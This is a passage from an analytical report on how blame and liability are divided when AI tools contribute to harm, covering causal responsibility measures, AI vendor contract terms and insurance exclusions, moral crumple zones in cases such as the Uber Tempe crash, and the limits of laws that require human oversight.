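*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) uses the best possible conduct as the baseline, which is stricter than the law's reasonable care. It also shows that the Shapley value can assign a party more blame for doing better. Suppose another nurse ignores the tool and writes every dose from memory, so that the probability of harm is 0.8 whether or not the tool works. This is slightly safer than approving a faulty tool's drafts unread, which has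 a 0.9 probability of harm. But the nurse's Shapley value is 0.7, compared with 0.375 for approving the drafts unread, because a better tool would no longer have helped the patient. An employer that disciplined staff according to their Shapley values would therefore discourage a small improvement.

The formula also shows what a verdict like *Benavides* would mean if it were purely about causation. An attentive driver would almost certainly have stopped at that junction, so we can assume that Tesla's failures alone would have caused no crash. If q is the chance that a distracted McGee would still have crashed in a car with better safeguards, Tesla's share is (1 − q)/2, which can never exceed 50% and is 33% when q is 0.34. The jurors may have believed something like that, or they may have reached 33% by weighing how badly each party behaved.

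The main practical obstacle is finding figures like q. With four parties (nurse, clinic, vendor and developer), there are 16 combinations of proper and improper conduct, and we learn the result of only one of them from the injury.

### Entropy and the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the human share when a person works with the same automated system again and again. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has none. The human share is

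H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Z is the final action and Y is everything the automation contributed. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action, and H(Z | Y) is what remains of it once someone knows what the automation did. If the automation's output always settles the action, the human share is 0. If the output gives no clue to the action, the share is 1.

Suppose an AI tool marks half of a clinic's drafts "send" and half "hold", and a nurse makes the final decision. A nurse who always follows the mark has a share of 0%. One who overrules one mark in 100 has a share of 8%, and one who overrules one in ten has 47%.

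Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a simulated weapon system that classifies objects as targets while a person decides whether to attack. They assumed that the operator knows the system's accuracy and combines its advice optimally with independent information. The operator's share fell below 20% once the system was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and almost to zero once it was three times as good. The share was 40–60% when both were equally good and 60–80% when both were equally poor. If the operator and the system's designers disagreed about how bad each kind of mistake was, the operator relied less on the system and the share rose.

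In this model, leaving time pressure aside, it makes no difference whether the operator must authorise each attack or can only veto it. The same would hold if the clinic sent drafts automatically unless a nurse objected, provided the nurse had time to read every draft. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop does not ensure that the human has any real influence.

The formula measures how much each party influences decisions but ignores whether that influence is good. A nurse who decided about each draft by tossing a coin would have a share of 100%, because the decision could not be predicted from the tool's mark. The measure also needs stable behaviour over many decisions, so it is unreliable while a nurse is learning or getting tired. Nobody can calculate it for a single overdose, because one event does not provide the distribution it needs.

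*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) uses two numbers to measure a person's responsibility for a single event. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable the decision was. In the paper's worked example, an alert system reports a problem, but the operator's own observation strongly suggests a false alarm. The probability of a real problem is 72% based on the alert alone, 1% based on the observation alone, and 8% based on both. The operator rejects the alert, and the problem turns out to be real. The operator's share of the information is 79%, and the rejection gets the top score for reasonableness. A person can therefore have most of the causal responsibility for a loss without having done anything wrong.

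The second number depends on the penalties that someone has to choose for each kind of error. The example sets the penalty at 20 for missing a real problem and 10 for a false alarm. If the penalty for a miss were 300, rejecting the alert would score almost zero at the same 8% probability.

### Causal models of human–AI decisions

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that Shapley values tend to blame whoever contributes most to a task. They compare two systems. In one, an AI model decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. In the other, the person decides every case. Blameworthiness is how much more likely a bad outcome is under the first system than under the second, or zero if it is no more likely. The analyst can discount it for the savings from using AI.

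They tested this on chest X-rays, with a weak image classifier as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. Sharing the work lowered the accuracy score from 0.896 to 0.831. They then sorted the errors:

- The stand-in doctor would have avoided 73 of the errors. They assign these to the AI and to whoever designed the flagging.
- The doctor would have made another 83 as well, but the AI never flagged them. They assign these to the AI and the designer too.
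- The AI flagged two cases that the doctor then got wrong. They assign these to the doctor.

Flagging the 83 cases would have changed nothing, so the assignment of responsibility for them rests on a rule that an AI system should always consider asking for help, not on causation. The two flagged errors are also a problem, because the framework defines them as beyond the abilities of both the AI and the doctor, which would be a good defence to a negligence claim. The causal model sorts the errors usefully, but the assignments of responsibility come from rules about duty that its designers added.

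Their other test, on essay grading, has the same baseline problem. GPT-4 replaced one of two human graders, and the pair's agreement with the correct scores was 0.478, where 1 is perfect. They reported the shortfall, 0.522, as blameworthiness. If two human graders had reached 0.7, GPT-4 would have caused only 0.222 of that shortfall.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin leave sequences of decisions for later work. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility among several agents who follow strategies under uncertainty. The shares depend on the strategies the agents chose.

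### Tracing contributions and keeping logs

Some researchers try to measure contributions from the record of the work. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) breaks the goals of a conversation with a model into specific requirements and traces which side introduced or influenced each one, much as copyright examiners ask who determined each element. In 638 real conversations, the models accounted for 11–26% of the shaping of goals, but for substantially more of the concrete, lower-level requirements. In a user study, seeing such an analysis shifted participants' ratings of who had contributed what by nearly two points on a five-point scale, so a user's memory of who made which choice is weak evidence in a dispute.

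With AI agents, researchers can also delete or replace one step in an agent's record, run the agent again from that point, and see whether the result changes. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes several versions of this method, including one that holds the history fixed and tries different messages from one agent in a team. Researchers use these methods to find which steps mattered for completing a task, but an investigator could also use them to find which steps led to harm.

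In the clinic, an investigator would need records from several places:

- The vendor, and perhaps the developer, would have the data sent to the model, the exact version and settings, and the draft it returned.
- The vendor's product would have logged which warnings the nurse saw, how long the draft stayed open, and what the nurse changed.
- The clinic would have the prescription, the staffing for that day and the training records.
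- The patient would have the instructions and nothing else.

The injured person depends on the likely defendants for almost all the evidence. Court orders for disclosure help only if the logs still exist. A developer that has withdrawn the model may be unable to generate the draft again.

Nobody can rerun the nurse's review either, because a nurse who knows that a patient was hurt will read the draft differently the second time. The clinic could instead plant wrong doses among ordinary drafts and count how many its nurses catch, which could provide an estimate of the 0.2 in the Shapley example.

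Employees may also avoid leaving logs of their AI use. Ye notes that managers can treat a record of AI use as proof that an employee did less real work, which gives employees a reason to use private tools. Ye cites a study of Chinese newsrooms in which journalists hid their use of AI from colleagues for fear of looking lazy. If a nurse pastes a chart into a personal chatbot account, the clinic has no log of it.

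### Contribution dissolution

More logging would not solve what Ye calls "contribution dissolution," in which human and AI contributions merge until nobody can separate them. For example, an editor asks a model about a story, the answer changes what the editor thinks the story is about, and the editor's next question reflects that change. After a few rounds, the article's angle has no single source. Calculating a Shapley value would require knowing what the editor would have written without the model, which no one can find out.

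This objection is strong for news angles, research ideas and many diagnoses, where the tool changes how a person thinks. It is weaker for the overdose, because the wrong number came from the model and the clinic can test how often nurses catch such numbers. People can use the Shapley value without separating the effects of the two failures within the 0.65 they caused together, as long as they accept its rule for dividing that amount.

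Ye's other point holds even with perfect records, because a trace cannot establish who ought to answer for a judgement. The nurse wrote none of the draft, but checking the dose was the nurse's job. The doctor who correctly prescribed the drug was also a cause of the overdose, since there would have been no instructions without the prescription. Analysts leave the doctor out because the doctor did nothing wrong, so they have made a judgement about duty before they start calculating.

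Ye proposes settling that question before any harm occurs. An institution would choose the judgements that matter most and name a person for each. That person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and correct mistakes. The institution would not need a record of every prompt. In the clinic, one such judgement would be that the dose matches the prescription. The proposal makes it clear who has to answer, but it is fair only if that person has the time and information to make the judgement.

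Causal measures still have a use in court. An expert could present the 58–42 split as evidence of the strength of each party's causal connection to the harm, one of the American Law Institute's two factors for dividing responsibility. The expert would have to state the assumed baseline so that the other side could challenge it. Ferey and Dehez suggest the Shapley value as a benchmark when one defendant has paid the whole loss and claims contribution from the others.

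Measures of causal weight do not capture the other factor, the nature of each party's conduct. Suppose two vendors' tools make the same errors at the same rate. One vendor tested its tool for a year and missed the fault, while the other read customers' complaints about wrong doses and hid them. The degree of responsibility and the Shapley value with equal weights are the same for both. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame would be higher for the second vendor because it knew about the errors, but would not reflect that it hid the complaints. A jury should give the second vendor a much larger share of the fault.

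## How contracts and insurance shift the cost

A jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, which determines what that party owes the victim. But the companies in an AI supply chain have usually signed contracts that divide the cost differently, and insurers may cover part of what each party has to pay, or none of it. As a result, a party with a small share of the fault can bear most of the loss.

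### What users and customers accept

Most AI companies' terms include a disclaimer of any promise about quality, a cap on what the company will pay if it is liable anyway, and a clause making the customer responsible for checking outputs. Many add an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses when an outsider sues.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals outside Europe, offer ChatGPT "as is". Users must evaluate outputs before relying on them or sharing them, and accept that they use outputs at their "sole risk". If OpenAI is still liable, it owes at most the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous 12 months. For a user who has paid $20 a month for the past year, that is $240. A business that uses the service on these terms must also indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims arising from its use, but individuals don't have to.

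Companies that build on Anthropic's models sign its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude liability for lost profits. The cap also applies to negligence and strict product liability claims. The customer decides whether a person should review outputs, and must warn its own users that factual statements may be false. The customer also indemnifies Anthropic against claims over data the customer supplied or over uses that break Anthropic's rules.

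In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 such documents for nine AI coding tools. The companies generally give users any rights the companies have in the output, along with responsibility for it. Anthropic's consumer terms have the same $100 floor as OpenAI's. Replit and Cursor make users indemnify them against some claims. Treude argues that these contracts treat everything an agent does as the user's own act, and that this suits a programmer accepting a few suggested lines but not an agent that plans and makes changes on its own. In its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, OpenAI has since explicitly made users responsible for supervising its agents appropriately and for "actions they take and content they share on your behalf".

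Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the consumer terms of six chatbots and found that none promised accuracy, even to paying users. All six made users responsible for outputs. Pandit and colleagues object that users cannot fulfil this responsibility because they have no control over the model and get no information about how it works. This objection is right about an image that copies an obscure illustration, which a user is unlikely to recognise, but too strong for an invented citation, which anyone can look up.

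### Promises to defend customers against copyright claims

Copyright is the big exception to this pattern. If a rights holder sues a business customer over an output, OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to defend the customer and pay the damages. Anthropic's promise expressly includes claims about its training data and is not subject to its liability cap. OpenAI's terms for individuals include no such promise.

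Neither company pays if the customer knew or should have known that the output infringed, or if it had no right to the material it put in. Both exclude trade mark claims over outputs that a customer uses in business, so neither promise would cover a customer sued over a stray watermark like those in the *Getty* case. OpenAI also does not pay if the customer switched off or ignored its citation, filtering or safety features.

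OpenAI's and Anthropic's indemnities treat edited outputs differently. OpenAI's does not apply where the customer modified the output or combined it with other companies' products. Anthropic's is excluded only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the modification or combination. Suppose an output contains a cartoon fox copied from an illustrator, and a designer recolours the fox's scarf before printing it on a cereal box. Read literally, OpenAI's wording could mean the designer loses the whole indemnity. Under Anthropic's wording the designer would keep it, because the illustrator's claim is about the copied fox, not the recoloured scarf.

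*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proposes a simpler rule in which the company pays if the copied work appears too often in its training data, whatever the user did. This ties the cost to something the company controls. But the rule works only if the company has removed repeated works from its data and trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single item can influence a model.

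Neither company makes a comparable promise about physical injury. OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, but one of its documents requires customers to always verify the information and not to rely mainly on the output when making decisions about a patient. The document also says that OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* contrasts such disclaimers with the companies' promotion of health products. According to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, official guidance in Ontario tells healthcare organisations to be cautious when a vendor disclaims "high-risk" uses, because most healthcare is high-risk.

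### Why the clauses do not bind the patient

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The patient in the clinic case never accepted the vendor's terms or the developer's, so the liability caps in those terms do not reduce what the patient can collect. A vendor's disclaimer also does not relieve the clinic of its duty to the patient. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* likewise warns clinicians that contracts do not displace their legal duties.

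An injured user is in a weaker position, having accepted the terms. OpenAI's terms for individuals also send most disputes to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days. But the law overrides some of these clauses, and OpenAI acknowledges in the terms that parts of them may not apply everywhere:

- In England, under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. It can limit liability for other negligently caused losses only if the limit is reasonable.
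- Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. EU consumer law also makes unfair terms unenforceable against consumers, and Pandit and colleagues think many chatbot terms could fail that test.
- American courts stopped enforcing most such disclaimers for physical products decades ago. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), a car's steering failed and the maker pointed to a printed warranty that promised only replacement parts. New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce the limit. Disclaimers for software have largely survived, so much depends on whether courts treat an AI system as a product.

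These rules protect victims and leave businesses fairly free to move the cost between themselves. In *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), a careless excavator driver killed a man, and the victim's widow collected damages from the company that had hired out the excavator and driver. The English Court of Appeal let the company recover the money from its customer, as the hire contract provided, because the 1977 Act was meant to protect the widow, who had already been paid.

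### The clinic's share under a capped contract

Under the split in the earlier verdict, the clinic is responsible for 50% of a $1,000,000 loss, the vendor for 30% and the developer for 20%. All three can pay. The clinic pays the vendor $24,000 a year, and their contract caps each side's liability to the other at 12 months' fees. The vendor pays the developer $60,000 under a similar contract. The clinic has no contract with the developer.

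Under several liability the caps change nothing, because nobody has to claim contribution. Under joint and several liability, the patient could collect everything from the clinic, which would then claim contribution from the vendor and the developer. If the vendor's cap covers that claim, the clinic gets $24,000 from the vendor instead of $300,000, plus $200,000 from the developer, and bears the remaining $776,000. The vendor then pays 2.4% of the loss despite having 30% of the fault.

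The cap works in both directions, so if the patient collects from the vendor instead, the vendor can recover only $24,000 from the clinic and $60,000 from the developer.

| Joint and several liability | Clinic bears | Vendor bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract terms | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Caps, patient collects from clinic | $776,000 | $24,000 | $200,000 |
| Caps, patient collects from vendor | $24,000 | $916,000 | $60,000 |
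| Clinic indemnifies vendor | $800,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

The last row assumes that the clinic promised to cover any claim against the vendor over the clinic's use of the tool. This indemnity clause hurts the clinic under several liability too, because the vendor pays the patient $300,000 and then recovers it from the clinic. Many American courts enforce such a promise for the vendor's own negligence only if the wording is clear. Clinics therefore have more reason to check an indemnity than a cap.

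A British article, *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, describes the same danger for individual doctors. A doctor who has to compensate a patient can seek contribution from the software company under a 1978 statute. But the doctor first has to show that the company is liable, and the company's contract may have excluded the claim.

### What insurers are doing

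Until recently, a business's ordinary policies covered many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance, which covers businesses against claims for injury and property damage. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI. ISO defines this as a machine-based system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion, for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone.

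Insurers worry that one fault can produce many claims at once. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a miscalibrated vision system that passes a run of defective goods. A dosing tool with the same fault in every clinic would be worse. Insurers also have little past data to price this risk.

Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports a count of state filings up to 31 July 2026 that found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, 2,369 of them in force. These records are permissions to use the wording, so they don't show how many policies contain it. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer interviewed in Jergler's (2026) *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, expected that nobody would know how widely insurers use the exclusions until policies came up for renewal.

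Rosanes explains that the exclusions require only that a claim arise from generative AI, however small its part in the work, so a builder who used it for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim that the estimate contributed to. Even if a jury blamed an overdose mainly on a clinic's staffing, the insurer could argue that the whole loss arose from an AI-generated draft. The clinic would have a decent reply, since American courts usually read ambiguous exclusions against the insurer, but it would have to litigate the point while owing the patient money.

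Malpractice insurance normally covers errors in patient care, so the ISO forms may not be the clinic's main problem. Suppose the clinic's malpractice policy has a $25,000 deductible and a $1,000,000 limit. When the vendor's cap applies, the clinic bears $776,000, of which the insurer pays $751,000. The insurer usually takes over the clinic's claim against the vendor, but the cap also limits what the insurer can recover. If the policy excludes AI, the clinic owes the full $776,000. If the clinic cannot pay, the patient may have to pursue the other companies.

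A further problem, described in Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, is that insurers are narrowing each kind of policy separately. A claim that a hiring tool discriminated belongs under employment insurance, and a claim that software failed belongs under technology insurance, so whether the same event is covered can depend on how the victim's lawyer describes it.

Other insurers sell the missing cover. Underwriters at the Lloyd's market in London back Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, which pays up to $25 million per customer and $5 million per model. It covers financial losses from wrong outputs and mistakes by agents, but Armilla's description lists neither bodily injury nor healthcare. Testudo, another Lloyd's venture, planned to cover injuries from reliance on AI outputs, but not for vendors that customise a model, which would rule out the clinic's vendor. On 10 November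 2026 Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that may cover injury claims over AI output. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that underwriters consider how closely a business monitors its AI tools and how much authority it gives them. Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that no state guaranty fund pays if the insurer fails.

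### Whether contracts put the risk in the right place

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argues that contracts are the best way for two parties to divide foreseeable harms. Under his proposal, AI systems could negotiate the contracts, with more generous terms for a florist than for a hospital, and companies that took part would be shielded from tort claims. Ball thinks this would be more predictable than lawsuits, which he compares to a casino.

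The argument depends on customers knowing what they are buying. In the earlier example, a vendor's tool makes ten tenfold errors a year in a million drafts. Nurses miss two of them, causing $2,000,000 in losses, and a check that costs $200,000 would prevent 90% of that loss. If clinics pay the patients and then recover the vendor's 30% share, the vendor pays $600,000 a year, and the check saves it $540,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at $24,000 per error, it pays $48,000 a year, and the check saves it only $43,200, so it has no financial reason to install one.

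Contracts could provide for the check if clinics knew about the errors, because a thousand clinics would then each pay $200 more for a tool that has it. But a clinic that sends a thousand drafts a year would meet a tenfold error about once a century, while the vendor can see the pattern across all its customers. Ball accepts that his system would need minimum rules on what developers disclose. Without them, a cap protects vendors that know about the danger at the expense of clinics that don't.

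Unequal bargaining power is a separate problem. A large hospital chain can demand a higher cap or an indemnity for injuries, but a small clinic usually has to accept the standard terms or buy nothing. Ball concedes that consumers have little or no power to negotiate software contracts. The copyright promises show that AI companies will take on risk when business customers want it badly enough, and the companies can also reduce these risks by changing their training data and filters. A vendor that could add a cheap safeguard against injuries therefore has a harder time defending its lack of a similar promise about them.

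Contracts are least suited to protecting people who are not party to them. A reader of Ball's essay objected that the main dispute over AI liability is about careless developers and injured strangers who have no contract with each other. Ball's proposed contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but the two companies would choose the amount, and the patient would lose the right to sue without having agreed to it. A clinic and its vendor can reasonably divide the cost between themselves if both understand the risk and the patient can still recover the full loss from them.

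## Moral crumple zones and the limits of human oversight

A contract can leave a clinic paying for most of a vendor's mistake. People can also blame the wrong person, often whoever was nearest the machine when it failed. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The difference is that a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation, while the human takes the blame.

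Elish argues that when a company automates a task, much of the control passes to the software, and through it to the people who designed it and decided how to use it, but responsibility stays where it was. On a modern airliner the autopilot does most of the flying, yet American aviation rules still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this. Elish writes about how the press and the public perceive blame, not about theories of legal liability, but she thinks these perceptions influence official reports and the law. People may also not use their legal rights if they believe an accident was their own fault.

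### Three Mile Island and Flight 447

On 28 March 1979, workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were clearing a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and backup pumps started. But valves left closed after a test two days earlier blocked the backup water, and no indicator in the control room showed this. A relief valve also jammed open and drained the water that was left. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

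Two weeks later a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission that investigated it described problems throughout the plant's management, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Pushing the nose down ends a stall, but the nose rose so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, as if he had made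 things worse. The two control sticks were not linked, so neither pilot could feel that the other was doing the opposite. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

American news reports focused on the pilots, but Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not on this plane. Elish also points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under that standard, only the pilot can be at fault when a handover goes wrong.

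Three Mile Island supports the argument better than the plane crash does. Its operators acted on false information, and better operators might have done the same. The pilots had the authority to save the plane and, above 30,000 feet, enough time to do it. But they lacked practice, because the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated Airbuses. Their employer and the industry were largely responsible for that. Elish also offers little evidence about public blame, mostly a few headlines and a documentary. Experiments on how people assign blame are a better test.

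She herself gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. When technicians typed certain commands quickly, it released radiation but reported that it had not, so they repeated the dose. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and by the time the public heard of the accidents, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. An AI tool that visibly prints a wrong dose puts the nurse's reputation at greater risk, because afterwards everyone can see the number the nurse missed.

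### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat at the wheel to take over if it failed. Elish notes that within days the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against Vasquez.

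The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators reconstructed the last seconds:

- 5.6 seconds before impact, the software detected Herzberg. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discarded the record of where she had been. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.
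- 3.9 seconds before impact, the car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver would have seen her. Braking hard within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency braking, in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. By then it could not.
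- 0.02 seconds before impact, Vasquez began to steer. She had looked up about a second earlier.

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds, and her phone had been streaming a television show throughout.

Uber had also removed most of the safeguards that might have caught her lapse. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the radars might interfere with each other, although later tests suggested that this braking would have avoided the crash or made it much less severe. Five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber had no safety division. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators said in interviews that they occasionally encountered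 people crossing mid-block.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The agency does not assign legal fault. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Jones Day (2019) noted that the prosecutor gave no further explanation. According to Meyer (2019), Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

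Newsday (2023) reports both sides of that hearing. The prosecutor said that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone. They also said that with a single operator in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when".

Vasquez had more control than the person in a moral crumple zone is supposed to have. The road was visible, she knew her job, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber's decisions made her lapse likely and its consequences fatal, and no one at the company faced a criminal charge. Elish's concept is more useful here for asking how to divide the blame than for claiming that the operator was innocent. The civil jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the responsibility to an inattentive driver and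 33% to the carmaker. A criminal court cannot divide responsibility this way, and Vasquez was the only defendant in her case.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Vasquez was careless, but decades of research would predict such carelessness. Psychologists call the tendency to stop checking an automated system "automation complacency." The NTSB notes that it gets worse as the system gets better, because a person who never sees a failure stops looking for one. Supervisors of highly reliable systems, whose attention matters most, are therefore the least likely to be paying attention.

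In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, which the agency cites, volunteers did two flight tasks by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant, and about four in five when its reliability varied. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges did well. This is relevant to Tempe because removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do.

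Automation bias is a related problem, in which a person is paying attention but gives the machine's answer too much weight. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, all groups got about 80% of ratings right. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists got 20% right and the most experienced got 46%.

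Training may not be enough for people to catch an AI's errors. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and suggestions from a language model. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Those who received sound suggestions scored about 85% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received errors in three of the six cases scored about 73%. The trial was small, and doctors might be warier with a real patient, though they would also be busier.

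The clinic can expect the same difficulty. Suppose again that its vendor's tool makes ten tenfold dosing errors in a million drafts and nurses catch eight of them. A nurse who approves 400 drafts a shift will meet such an error once in 250 shifts, or roughly once a year. It is hard to stay alert for something so rare. Suppose the vendor then halves the error rate, but the nurses trust the tool more and catch only half the errors. Now 2.5 wrong doses per million drafts reach patients instead of two. More patients are harmed even though the tool has improved, and a nurse has approved each of the drafts that harmed them.

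Supervisors' skills decline along with their attention. A supervisor who has to take over usually faces a situation the automation could not handle, after months without practising even the easy cases. Flight 447's pilots had seconds to interpret conflicting alarms in a plane they seldom had to fly by hand.

### Laws that require a human

Lawmakers, however, have largely made human supervision their main safeguard. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that such supervision is becoming the default in American policy for AI in government, from the White House's national framework to state bills that require human review.

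The European Union's AI Act has the most developed rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

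These rules address several of Uber's mistakes. A deployer that gave a lone operator a monotonous job and never checked how it was going would struggle to show that it had supported its overseer. But Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch, and knowing about a bias does little to correct it, as the doctors in Pakistan showed.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can buy a risky tool and present the official overseeing it as the safeguard, without fixing the tool or asking whether to use one at all. When the tool does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official, who had the final say. Some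 of the policies call for "meaningful" oversight by people with the authority and competence to change the result. Green thinks this is better than a rubber stamp, but it still assumes that competent people can spot a bad recommendation.

The presence of a human decision-maker can help persuade a court to allow a disputed tool. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that the sentencing judge had seen a risk score calculated by a company that kept its formula secret. Wisconsin's highest court allowed such scores, with written warnings about their limits, partly because the judge kept discretion over the sentence. Its reasoning did not depend on how far judges actually depart from the scores.

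Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and produce evidence that its overseers can do what it expects of them. The public would then review the justification and approve or reject it. A clinic could gather such evidence by planting wrong doses and counting how many its nurses catch. Whether they caught 80% or 20%, the clinic would know how much protection their review provides, and at 20% it could no longer honestly call that review a check.

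People sometimes catch a machine's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines call workers in Pennsylvania who screened reports of child neglect with the help of a risk score. For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the scores. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about each family, which the fault did not affect. A radiologist looking at the same image as the AI does not have this separate source of information.

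The other reason to keep a person in charge is that somebody must be able to explain a decision and change it. A patient can ask a nurse why the dose went up, and the nurse can call the doctor. Removing the nurse would eliminate the scapegoat but leave the patient with nobody to ask. A check that catches eight errors in ten is also worth having, whatever its other faults.

Green's objection therefore applies much more strongly to relying on human oversight than to having it. In the clinic, the problem arises when the vendor leaves out the automatic comparison with the prescription because a nurse reads every draft. Similarly, engineers at Uber could disable the automatic braking because a human was there to brake.

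### What a supervisor needs

Holding supervisors answerable for a failure is fair only if they could realistically have prevented it. Prevention requires at least four things, and each was missing in at least one of these cases.

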